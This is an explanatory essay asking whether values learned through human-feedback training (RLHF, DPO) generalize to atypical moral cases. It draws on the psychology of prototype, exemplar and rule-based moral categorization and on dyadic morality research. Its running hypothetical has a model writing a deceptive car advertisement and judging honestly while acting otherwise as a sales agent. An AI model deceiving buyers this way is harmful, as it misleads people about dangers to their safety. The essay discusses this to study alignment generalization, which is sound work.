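# Do values trained from human feedback hold up in atypical moral situations?

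## What is the question, and how does human feedback shape a model's values?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. It is one of the main ways developers give a model its values, such as what it refuses to do, what it warns users about, and whose interests it takes into account. A common worry is that the judgments mostly cover familiar, clear-cut situations, and that the resulting values fail in less familiar ones.

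Suppose a man wants to sell a car with failing brakes and asks a model to write the advertisement. He might tell it to write that the brakes are new. Or he might ask it to mention, truthfully, that a mechanic inspected the brakes in May, and to leave out that she told him the car was unsafe to drive. The principle that one should not mislead a buyer about a danger to his life covers both requests. Claiming that the brakes are new is a typical case of dishonesty because it is a lie, the sort of example that comes to mind when someone asks for one. The second advertisement contains no false statement, so it is an atypical case, meaning a moral situation that lacks some of the usual features of its category.

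A value here is a standard that guides action. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) formalize a value as a function that takes a situation and its possible actions and returns one of those actions. Training pushes the function towards certain outputs on the situations in the training data. Its outputs elsewhere depend on how the model generalizes, so it is an open question whether honesty learned from examples of plain lies also gives the right result for the inspection in May.

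### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training. The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI published in 2022. Its developers first fine-tuned the base model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, mostly written by people. They then collected preference data by having people judge which of the model's answers were better for each of about 33,000 prompts.

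The comparisons go into a reward model, usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To get from scores to choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller has asked for the lie about new brakes. Answer A declines and offers honest wording, and the reward model scores it 2.0. Answer B writes the advertisement as requested and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82% chance that a person prefers A. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, since only the difference matters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded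 choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if she chose B.

A score is therefore much weaker than a measurement of goodness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with two answers to a medical question, one cautious, the other shorter but missing a critical caveat. A rater prefers the cautious one. Her choice does not reveal how much she cared about caution, how much she cared about brevity, or how she would rank two longer answers. The advertisements have the same problem. A preference for A over B fits both a reward model that marks down false statements and one that marks down misleading the buyer. The two models agree on the lie about new brakes, but they can rank the answers about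 the inspection in May in opposite orders. More labels about plain lies will not distinguish between them.

The last stage trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy in this role. The model answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the model's starting behaviour. For a single prompt, this trade-off has an exact solution. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the starting model was equally likely to produce A or B and never wrote anything else, and A scores 1.5 points higher, the model ends up choosing A 82% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5. Real training only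 approximates this solution because nobody can list every possible answer. The same formula applies when the scores are mistaken. If the reward model put the misleading advertisement 1.5 points above a refusal, and the two started out equally likely, the trained model would write the advertisement 95% of the time at β = 0.5.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It reads the exact solution backwards. If training multiplies probabilities by e^(r/β), then an answer's score must equal β times the logarithm of how much training has raised its probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which leaves

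P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]),

where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. Developers can fit this straight to the preference data, with no scoring stage and no reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that DPO still learns a reward model, only an implicit one, in the policy's own probabilities. So the ambiguity between "no false statements" and "no misleading the buyer" survives the simplification.

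Models now make some of the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training then proceeds as if a person had chosen. Most of the popular open datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of judgments by strong models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but have biases that run through the whole dataset. Developers have also begun to have models grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. Developers still use human data, and much of the industry regards it as a competitive advantage.

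Preference training is now one of many training stages. In 2026, training can include repeated rounds of it, long periods of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and sometimes a final merge of several specialist models into one. Some developers also train models on written principles and the reasons behind them. A model's values can therefore have several sources, which matters when deciding what to blame if those values fail.

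### Unusual in what way, and failing at what?

Atypical, rare, disputed and difficult cases are easily confused, but a case can be one of these without being the others. The advertisement about the inspection in May is atypical, but people sell used goods that way every day, few would defend it, and it is easy to see what is wrong with it. A stabbing with an antique bayonet is rare, but it is about as typical a wrong as one could find. Whether it is wrong to eat meat is a familiar question that people still disagree about. Finding out whether a pension formula short-changes part-time workers may take an afternoon with a spreadsheet, but there may be nothing left to dispute once the sums are done.

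Much of the research on models sorts cases by one of the other properties. *Morality is Contextual* (2025), for instance, takes its scenarios from a set of high-ambiguity dilemmas, where the verdict depends heavily on context, and leaves out low-ambiguity ones, where judgments are typically clear and uncontroversial. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that models mirror people's preferences in low-ambiguity cases and show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex ones. Ambiguity and complexity are closer to dispute and difficulty than to atypicality, so this finding doesn't confirm the worry. A model may not be making a mistake if it is unsure where people are divided, but it would be if it were unsure about the failing brakes.

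"Fail" can also mean different things. A model that writes the misleading advertisement may not have recognized that the mechanic's warning was important. It may have recognized this but concluded that omitting the warning is fine because every sentence in the advertisement is true. Or it may be able to explain, when a user asks, that such an advertisement deceives the buyer, but still write it when working as a sales agent with twenty cars to sell.

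Researchers call the ability to pick out what matters moral sensitivity, and one test of it in language models gave fairly encouraging results. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 1,000 short moral cases, both in a clean version and with distractions such as irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated chat histories. With the distractions, the models often listed a different number of morally relevant features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. However, Kilov and colleagues favoured cases whose wording most clearly expressed the intended moral theme, as scored with a dictionary of moral vocabulary. The result therefore probably applies to typical cases with distractions added, rather than to cases such as an advertisement in which every word is innocent.

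*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) divides the process of reaching a verdict more finely: finding the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that agrees with the weighing. In its comparison, grading rubrics that frontier models wrote for moral cases captured 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by people, and contained at least 2.26 times as many unique considerations. This is good evidence that the models can find relevant facts and turn them into considerations, but little evidence of how well they weigh them, since a model can list more considerations and still reach a bad verdict.

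*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model abilities, separates moral judgment, moral motivation, and carrying out a decision despite opposition. It defines moral motivation as consistency between a model's stated principles and its actual outputs. An evaluation that only collects a model's opinions cannot detect a gap between those opinions and the model's conduct, such as when it judges well but acts badly.

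Good results on familiar cases can also hide what a model has learned. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up a distinction from Haas and colleagues between moral performance (producing acceptable outputs) and moral competence (producing them for the right reasons). A model that has learned nothing about honesty beyond avoiding false statements will pass any test that checks only for plain lies.

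### The worry as an argument

With these distinctions in place, the worry looks like this:

1. Moral categories have typical and atypical members.
2. Feedback data crowd around the typical ones.
3. A learner fitted to those data extends its judgments to new cases by resemblance.
4. In some cases that matter, resemblance leads to the wrong answer.
5. Therefore the values that a model learns from feedback fail in those cases.

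A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, makes a similar point using an image classifier trained on forks with three to five tines. A fork with two or six tines falls within the range of the training examples in material, overall shape and lighting, but outside it in number of tines. According to the post, the classifier is quite likely to get such a fork wrong. The post recommends adding more edge cases to the training set, after careful thought about how the system should classify them.

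Each premise can be tested separately. Premise 1 is a matter for psychology, where it is unresolved whether people compare a new case with a summary of the category or with particular cases they remember. A related question is how models represent moral categories. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 models and found that they often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve differences of typicality within a category. If this is right, a case that people see as close to a plain lie may not be close to one in the model's internal representation.

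We can check Premise 2 by counting examples in the data. Liu and colleagues did a related count. They took values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, then searched six public preference datasets for pairs of answers in which one clearly served a given value better. Of 66 values, 49 had enough examples for a training set of 4,000 pairs, so some values have thin coverage in public data. We can't tell from this count whether the pairs about honesty, for example, are nearly all about plain lies.

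Testing premise 3 requires training data in which two explanations of people's choices make the same predictions, followed by a test in which their predictions differ. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built their Deep Value Benchmark this way. Its training examples pair a moral value with a superficial feature of the text, so a model's later choices can show which of the two it learned. Such a test doesn't require settling any moral question. But it does matter what "resemblance" means, because the written descriptions of values reveal little about how training on one value affects others. When Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on others, similarity between the descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations when applying the values predicted it much better,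 with a correlation of up to 0.45.

Unlike the other premises, premise 4 can only be tested against a standard for the right answer. That standard is easy to set in the case of the failing brakes. But when people disagree about a situation or have never thought about it, no experiment on a model can supply one.

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion follows only if nothing else shapes the model's behavior where the feedback data run out. A base model has already read a great deal about half-truths, fraud and used-car salesmen before feedback training, and this may be enough for its honesty to extend to the inspection in May. A model might also mishandle atypical cases because of what it absorbed from ordinary text rather than from feedback. Showing that feedback training causes such mistakes therefore requires both finding them in a finished assistant and comparing the model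 before and after feedback training.

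## Do people sort right from wrong by resemblance to familiar cases?

The ideas that categories have typical members and that people judge new cases by resemblance come from psychological research on everyday categories such as fruit and furniture. That research began as a challenge to the classical view of concepts, which holds that someone who has a concept knows a set of conditions for membership, perhaps without being able to state them. Every member meets all the conditions, and anything that meets them all is a member. For example, a whole number is even if and only if it is divisible by two, so 798 is exactly as even as 400.

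If people's concept of dishonesty had this form, the truthful advertisement about the inspection in May would be either dishonest or not, with nothing in between. Its lack of resemblance to a plain lie would not affect whether it counted as dishonest.

### Why an apple seems more of a fruit than an olive

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that people see some members of everyday categories as more typical than others. Among fruits, for example, people consistently rate apples as most typical, followed by lemons, coconuts and olives. Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* reports that people agree on such ratings even when they disagree about where a category ends. The ratings also predict how quickly people confirm that something belongs to a category, which members they list first, and which ones children learn earliest, with typical members ahead in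 each case. Typicality also affects which descriptions sound natural, so "technically a bird" suits a penguin but sounds odd for a robin.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these typicality ratings. They took six categories with 20 members each and asked 400 students to list the attributes of a few members. They weighted each attribute by the number of members that had it, then scored each member by adding up the weights of its attributes. They called this score family resemblance, after Wittgenstein's idea that overlapping similarities can unite a category when no single feature does. The scores closely matched the typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Yet four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, such as "you eat it" for fruit, which is also true of many other things,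 and the other two had none.

People who heard about this result usually insisted that there must be many common attributes, even when they could not name one that had no exceptions. Rosch and Mervis offered the plausible explanation that people think of a category through its best examples, which do have many attributes in common. The five most typical vehicles in their study shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Someone who thinks of the best examples will easily find a definition that fits them and won't think of the exceptions. This could happen with dishonesty too. A person who thinks of five plain lies will notice that each contains a false statement, and may conclude that dishonesty consists of making false statements.

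These findings do not quite refute the classical view, because a person can have both a definition and a sense of typicality. In 1983, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman reported that people rate some even numbers as better examples than others, preferring 400 to 798, although evenness has a sharp definition. Borderline cases are a bigger problem for the classical view. In *Natural categories*, 30 Princeton students decided which items belonged to which categories, in more than one session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. For items of middling typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions. Someone who applies a stored definition should give the same answer each time, unless the definition is vague.

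None of this shows what people store in memory. Rosch warned that a prototype is only a convenient way of talking about typicality judgments, which are compatible with many accounts of how people represent, learn and apply categories.

### Averages and remembered cases

On a prototype model, people store a summary of a category as a list of characteristic features, each with a weight. Something belongs to the category if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a person's prototype of dishonesty gives a weight of 4 to making a false statement, 3 to hiding something the other person needs to know, and 2 to profiting from it, with a threshold of 6. The advertisement that claims the brakes are new has all three features and scores 9, so it counts as dishonest. The one about the inspection in May doesn't count, because it makes no false statement and scores only 5.

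On an exemplar model, people store individual cases and compare new ones with them. The best-known example is Robert Nosofsky's model from 1986, which *The generalized context model* (2012) describes. Each stored case is a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways in which cases can differ. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* gives the distance between cases i and j as

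d_ij = (Σ_m |x_im − x_jm|^r)^(1/r),

where x_im is the position of case i on dimension m. With r = 1, the distance is the sum of the differences on each dimension, which suits dimensions that people can easily attend to separately. With r = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, which suits dimensions that people perceive as a blend. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance, and the probability of a category is its share of the total similarity:

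similarity = e^(−c × distance)

P(wrong) = S_wrong / (S_wrong + S_innocent).

S_wrong is the summed similarity of the new case to all stored wrong acts, S_innocent is the same for innocent acts, and c sets how steeply similarity falls.

With c = 1, a new case at distance 1 from the only stored wrong act and distance 3 from the only stored innocent one has similarities of 0.368 and 0.050, so the model classifies it as wrong with probability 0.88. If the distances are 8 and 10 instead, the similarities shrink to about 0.00034 and 0.00005, and their total is about 1,100 times smaller, but the probability is still 0.88. With one stored case on each side, the probability depends only on the difference between the distances, just as the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. The model therefore gives a case that hardly resembles either stored case the same probability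 as a familiar one when that difference is the same.

The total similarity shows that the distant case is unfamiliar, and Nosofsky's account uses it to explain how people recognize things they have seen before. A person may sense that a case is strange and hesitate, but a system that outputs only the probability gives no sign that the case is unfamiliar. The probability stays at 0.88 because the formula makes similarity fall exponentially with distance. If similarity fell as 1/distance instead, the probability would drop from 0.75 for the near case to 0.56 for the distant one.

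The number of stored cases also matters. Ten wrong acts at distance 3 from the new case have a combined similarity of 0.50, while a single innocent act at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.37. The model would classify the new case as wrong with probability 0.58, even though the most similar stored case is innocent.

Prototype and exemplar models often agree, but they can disagree sharply about atypical cases. For example, suppose advertisements are arranged along a line, with three plain lies at 0, an honest advertisement at 5, and a truthful advertisement that hid a cracked engine at 8. The new advertisement, about the inspection in May, is at 7. A prototype model that uses the same similarity formula compares it with the average of the four dishonest advertisements, which is at 2. The honest advertisement is much closer, so the model gives a probability of only 0.05 that the new one is dishonest.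 An exemplar model also compares it with the cracked-engine advertisement, one unit away, and gives a probability of 0.73. Remembering one odd case may be enough for an exemplar learner to classify similar ones correctly.

Attention can undo this advantage. In Nosofsky's model, attention makes some dimensions count more toward similarity and others count less. Someone who attends only to whether each statement is true will see the advertisement about the inspection in May as just like an honest one, whatever else she remembers.

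Neither kind of model accounts for everything psychologists have found. Machery concludes that every current theory of concepts fails to explain some of the known phenomena.

### Is morality like fruit?

Philosophers have often treated moral concepts in the classical way, as defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates objects that nobody should return weapons to a friend who has gone mad, and they give up the definition. Stich (2012, first published 1993) argues in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation* that testing definitions against counterexamples makes sense only if people already have tacit knowledge of such conditions and use it to judge the counterexamples.

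Stich finds the same assumption in an exercise from his own teaching. Most of his students see nothing wrong with raising pigs for food, so he asks them why it would be wrong to raise human babies for food. They can't appeal to intelligence, since an adult pig is more intelligent than a baby. When they suggest the baby's potential, he asks about babies who lack it. When they suggest species, he asks them to imagine that Icelanders turn out to be a different species. If people store moral concepts the way they seem to store the concept of fruit, the conditions the students are looking for do not exist. Stich thinks this would explain why philosophers have had so little success finding them, and perhaps why moral teachers prefer parables and fables to definitions.

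But this condition is far from certain. Stich knew of no experiments on how people represent moral concepts, and he pointed out that concepts in different domains may work differently. *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, by Park, describes a study by James Hampton that supports this caution. Hampton looked for prototype structure in eight abstract concepts and found it in some, including crime, but not in others, such as belief. Stich's argument is also only about how people represent moral concepts. Whether morality itself has exceptionless principles, which moral particularists deny, is a separate question.

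In work from 1989 onwards, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that children learn morality in much the same way that artificial neural networks learn to sort labelled examples without being given a rule. Training divides a network's space of internal states into regions, with the most typical members of a category near the middle of its region. Children meet many situations that adults describe as cruel, unfair or kind, and gradually learn to recognize new ones and respond to them. In his view, the rules people quote are rough summaries of this skill, and moral disagreements are often about which prototype, or typical case, a situation fits.

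Churchland's account is the closest of these to premise 3, and it starts from the same kind of learner. However, he was extrapolating from networks that did much simpler tasks, and he had no experiments on moral judgment to support this. *Prototypes, exemplars, and theoretical & applied ethics* (2013) criticizes philosophers for assuming that moral concepts have this structure without testing it.

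Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, ran three experiments with about 250 Americans in each. He distinguished between which acts people count as moral violations and what features they think such acts have. Participants judged 25 acts that earlier raters had considered about equally wrong on average, including harmful, unfair, disloyal, disrespectful and "impure" acts. Depending on the study, they rated how wrong each act was, whether it would still be wrong in a country that had agreed to allow it, and whether it was harmful in itself.

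More conservative participants gave higher ratings to disloyal, disrespectful and impure acts on all three questions, and more analytic thinkers generally gave them lower ratings. Most of these correlations were modest, between 0.1 and 0.4 in size. Landy concludes that people largely share an idea of what moral violations are like but differ in which acts they include. He notes that this is compatible with prototype and exemplar theories but also with the classical view, so we can't infer from his results how people represent the category. The results do suggest that an act can be a clear violation to one person and hardly a violation to another. If so, a case is typical or atypical only relative to some group of people, which matters when a model is trained on feedback from a few hundred paid raters.

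McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, agree that moral judgment is a kind of categorization, but think that people form the categories afresh in each context rather than relying on stable prototypes. They compare moral categories to "things to pack into a suitcase", a category that people put together when they need to pack, and more easily if they travel often. They also cite an experiment in which people were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about someone using one when a boat sank than after reading about a well-worn one. Participants knew the same facts about basketballs in both conditions, but the context affected which facts came to mind. Similarly, a professor may see copied text as plainly wrong while grading papers, but care little about it while thinking about her colleagues' insecure contracts.

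Practice makes some of these judgments stable. A child who keeps hearing that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong will come to judge both automatically, and may group them together as hurting people. McHugh and colleagues regard this as a habit, though it may look like following a rule. On their account, a wrong is also typical because people have met it often and consistently judged it to be wrong. Typicality is therefore separate from severity and from fit with a template such as the moral dyad, in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim. Taboos show how people can learn a verdict without learning the reasons for it. Many people condemn consensual incest but struggle to say why, perhaps because they have rarely heard anyone say more about it than that it is wrong.

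This theory is hard to disprove because it can accommodate almost any variation in people's judgments, and nobody can reconstruct a person's entire learning history to check it. McHugh and colleagues themselves describe the parallels between moral judgment and ordinary categorization as suggestive. But their account of typicality is testable in principle. Among equally severe acts, those people have encountered and condemned most often should seem the most typical. This might be easier to test on a language model than on a person, since the model's developers have a record of what it learned from.

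### The case for rules

The main alternative is that people judge by rules or theories, even if they cannot state them. John Rawls compared moral judgment with grammar. Speakers of a language can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and Rawls thought that unstated principles might lie behind our moral judgments too. Stich explains that these principles and the facts of a case should together entail a person's judgment, at least when the judgment is clear and nothing is distorting it. The principles could be numerous and very complex, and some of their structure may be innate. Chomsky argued the same about grammar, on the grounds that children hear too little language to work out the rules from scratch.

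The best evidence for this view is that people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. They tend to think it is worse to kill one person in order to use his body to stop a runaway tram than to divert the tram to a track where it will kill him, even if five people survive either way. Philosophers call the principle behind this distinction the doctrine of double effect, and many people apply it without being able to state it. The cases differ in the causal role of the death, which is quite an abstract property to pick up from resemblance.

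McHugh and colleagues admit that their theory does not directly predict this finding. They reply that people could learn the distinction between a means and a side effect from the judgments of those around them, just as they learn other moral categories. That's possible, but the learner would still have to represent the distinction, and a resemblance model that gives it enough weight is hard to tell apart from a rule.

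A related view, the theory-theory, is that concepts contain small theories about what makes something a member. Park illustrates it with an experiment by Frank Keil. People heard a story about an animal that looked and sounded like a horse, wore a saddle, and ate oats and hay, but that scientists discovered had the insides of a cow. Older children and adults judged it to be a cow, so their beliefs about what makes an animal a cow must have overridden its resemblance to a horse. A moral equivalent would be an advertisement that resembles an honest one in every sentence but that people condemn because of what it does to the buyer.

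Park argues that moral concepts contain theories too, citing experiments that other researchers designed for other purposes. In one, Joshua Greene and colleagues gave people dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill a group of villagers. Watching for the number five in a stream of digits slowed people down when they chose to save more lives, but not when they refused. This suggests that the choice to save more lives involved deliberate calculation rather than a quick comparison with familiar cases. In another experiment, people condemned a property developer more for building on toxic land after a 40% clean-up than for selling the land to a lesser-known developer who built on it with no clean-up. Park takes this as evidence that people apply a causal principle that puts more blame on those who cause harm directly.

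This evidence is weaker than the evidence from double effect. Direct causation could be a feature with a large weight in people's prototype of wrongdoing. McHugh and colleagues also expect slow deliberation in cases that people have not practised. Park argues only that people sometimes use theories in moral judgment, and allows that they may use prototypes at other times.

Unless moral rules are innate, people have to learn them, and unrepresentative examples can mislead a rule learner too. In 2016, Shaun Nichols and colleagues proposed that people use a form of statistical reasoning to infer the scope of moral rules from examples. Suppose a learner is deciding between a narrow rule against making false statements and a broad rule against misleading people, and twice as many kinds of act would break the broad rule. If she assumes that each example is a random violation of the true rule, any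 given plain lie is twice as likely to appear under the narrow rule. After five plain lies, the odds favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1, assuming she began with no preference. She will probably conclude that the advertisement about the inspection in May is fine, and her reasoning will be sound given the examples she had. One example of a truthful advertisement that counts as a violation would rule out the narrow rule.

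### What each view predicts for atypical cases

If people compare cases with a prototype, they should be slow and inconsistent in judging the advertisement about the May inspection, and more of them should find it acceptable the fewer of the usual features of a lie it has. If they compare it with exemplars, their verdict should depend on which cases they remember. Someone who once bought a bad car after reading such an advertisement should recognize the trick at once. McHugh and colleagues would expect the same person to judge the advertisement differently when buying a car than when selling one.

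If people follow a rule, resemblance should make little difference once they know the facts. For example, an advertisement can mislead without saying anything false. People with a rule against misleading others should condemn it as firmly as a plain lie, while people with a rule against false statements should accept it as readily as an honest advertisement. Researchers can test this by varying how much a case resembles a plain lie while keeping its morally relevant features the same. People who judge by resemblance should change their judgments gradually as the case changes, while people who follow a rule should change theirs only when the case crosses the rule's boundary.

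The evidence from bookends and double effect points in different directions, so people probably rely on both resemblance and rules. To the extent that raters rely on resemblance, their preferences will be least consistent in atypical cases, so a label on such a case will give a reward model less information than a label on a plain lie. But premise 3 is about the reward model, and it could be true even if every rater follows a rule, because the raters' choices alone do not show which rule they follow.

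## What does a typical wrong look like, and how are untypical ones judged?

If people judge partly by resemblance, their judgment of a new act depends on what they compare it with. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray asked 100 people to write down the first morally wrong act that came to mind. More than 90% named an act in which one person hurts another, such as murder, theft, adultery or abuse. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people form a template from such acts and condemn any other act to the extent that it fits the template.

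An act can fit the template even when readers don't know what the act is. In "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried," the verb is invented, but readers still assume that the man did something wrong. The sentence gives them an agent who acts on purpose, a vulnerable victim, and suffering that he seems to have caused, which together make up the moral dyad.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, compare the template to a series of 15 drawings in which Picasso reduced a bull to about a dozen lines. The last drawing leaves out what distinguishes one bull from another but is still recognizable as a bull. Gray and colleagues describe the two parties in terms of the minds people see in them. In an earlier survey, people rated minds along two independent dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel).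 They saw both in adult humans, mostly experience in children and animals, and mostly agency in God and Google. The more agency people saw in something, the more responsibility they gave it, and the more experience they saw in it, the more rights they gave it.

In later versions of the theory, condemnation depends on three ingredients: a broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, but nobody feels bad about it. Spitting in one's own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts people, but few would call it immoral, which the theory attributes to the lack of perceived harm. Harm in the theory requires intent, so an earthquake does none. But the harm only has to be perceived. Many Brahmins in India think it gravely wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. An outsider may see no victim, but these Brahmins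 believe the meal condemns the father's soul to suffer.

An act should seem worse the more the agent can plan, the more the victim can feel, and the more clearly the agent caused the victim's suffering. People would be outraged if a chief executive slapped a two-year-old, but few would blame a one-year-old for squashing an ant.

### From harm to wrongness and back

According to the theory, the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it seems. Its proponents call this step from harm to wrongness dyadic comparison. Hester, Payne and Gray tested the idea by having people quickly judge sentences containing the made-up verb "gish". People condemned John more if he gished Mary than if he just gished, more if he did it intentionally than by accident, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. Because the verb has no meaning, participants could not have learned beforehand that gishing is wrong.

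Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, ran a similar test with a realistic act. Each of 196 Americans read one of four stories about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. The illness was either extremely contagious or not contagious, and Jordan either looked normal or had oozing boils. Participants then rated how much they saw Jordan's behaviour as a moral issue. Contagiousness accounted for 34% of the variation in their ratings, while the boils accounted for 0.2%, no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that harm can turn an act into a moral issue, although the ratings did not directly measure how wrong people thought Jordan's behaviour was.

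Evidence from reaction times is harder to interpret. People took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful and about 850 for disrespect and gossip, and they showed the same pattern when classifying the acts as immoral. This fits the idea of a template, but people have also heard murder condemned all their lives, and practice alone could make them faster.

People also tend to see harm in an act once it seems wrong, an effect called dyadic completion. In one study, 40% of participants said that defiling a dead animal could harm the animal, 35% the person doing it, and 5% society. A dead animal cannot suffer, so many of the participants seem to have imagined a victim. Gray, Schein and Ward found a similar effect with a less direct measure. After reading about acts such as desecrating a Bible, people saw more suffering in pictures of children, but not more boredom.

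Rottman, Young and Kelemen found both effects in seven-year-olds. They told the children about invented acts, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that an act was harmful judged it wrong, even three months later. Those who heard only that it was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm.

If perceptions of harm and judgments of wrongness influence each other, a correlation between ratings of the two cannot show which came first. A person's own explanation cannot show this either, because someone who condemns an act because it is harmful and someone who sees harm in it because she already condemns it may both say that it hurts people.

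### Are there wrongs without victims?

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed the best-known rival, moral foundations theory. They argue that evolution has prepared people to acquire at least five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They think concern for purity began as an aversion to poisonous food and diseased corpses, and later extended to sex, the body and sacred things. If they are right, people can condemn an impure act even if they don't think it hurts anyone.

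Haidt's most famous evidence is an unpublished study from 2000. Participants read about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual sex, use contraception and keep it secret. The participants condemned the act and gave reasons, such as the risk of deformed children. The experimenter rejected each reason by citing details of the story. Participants eventually ran out of reasons but did not change their verdict, a reaction known as moral dumbfounding. Haidt concluded that an intuition had produced the verdict and that the reasons came afterwards.

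This conclusion assumes that participants believed the story. When Royzman, Kim and Leeman repeated the procedure in 2015 and asked participants about this, many did not accept that the sex would have no bad consequences. Their doubt was reasonable, since incest usually has victims. In an older study of adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil, 64% thought consensual incest deserved punishment and 59% named someone it would damage. So people may have run out of reasons only because the experimenter had ruled out harm, the reason they believed.

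But these figures do not show that harm was their original reason, because dyadic completion would also lead people who already condemned incest to see victims in it. In a more informative experiment, Gray, Schein and Ward found that people saw more harm in supposedly harmless acts when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to think. If people invented the harm afterwards as an excuse, they should have seen more of it when they had more time.

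Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, object to the scenarios themselves. A standard harm scenario describes an adult sticking a pin into a child's hand. Standard purity scenarios have featured people who sell their souls, get a tail by plastic surgery, or roll around in urine as performance art. Gray and Keeney found that the purity scenarios were weirder and less severe than the harm scenarios researchers compared them with. So when people judged the two sets differently, the cause could have been the moral content, the weirdness or the severity.

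The difference in severity can make it seem that people think differently about two kinds of wrong. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that whether an act was intentional matters less for incest than for killing, and they took this as a sign that people judge the two in different ways. But people also rate murder as worse than incest. Suppose that a lack of intention halves people's condemnation of any act. A rating of 80 would then fall by 40 points and a rating of 40 by only 20, even though the proportional effect is the same.

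Weirdness could also distort the comparison, since a bizarre act breaks a norm whatever else is wrong with it. Gray and Keeney found that perceived harm still correlated with people's condemnation of the purity scenarios (r = 0.70), though this could reflect completion as well as comparison.

Anyone who wants to know how people judge atypical cases has to study bizarre acts. Critics have likened this research to basing a theory of mammals on the platypus, and their comparison is a good reason to keep such acts out of a theory of everyday moral judgment.

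### A little impurity and a lot

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, controlled for severity by choosing harmful and impure acts that people rated about equally wrong. They then varied the amount or frequency of each act, using the same words for both kinds. For example, a person throws a small or large rock at a farm animal, or eats a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse. On a 0-to-100 scale, the larger dose raised the average wrongness rating by 14.6 points for harmful acts but only 4.2 points for impure acts. The increases were 12.0 and 2.9 points in a second study, and 9.4 and 4.4 points in a third that used tiny doses such as a drop or a teaspoon. The three studies had 426 participants in total.

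Rottman and Young propose that people judge impurity mainly by whether there is any trace of it. Another possible explanation is that the same words may not change the consequences by the same amount. A large rock injures an animal more than a small one, but eating more of a corpse need not hurt anyone more. On the dyadic theory, a larger dose that adds no harm should add little wrongness.

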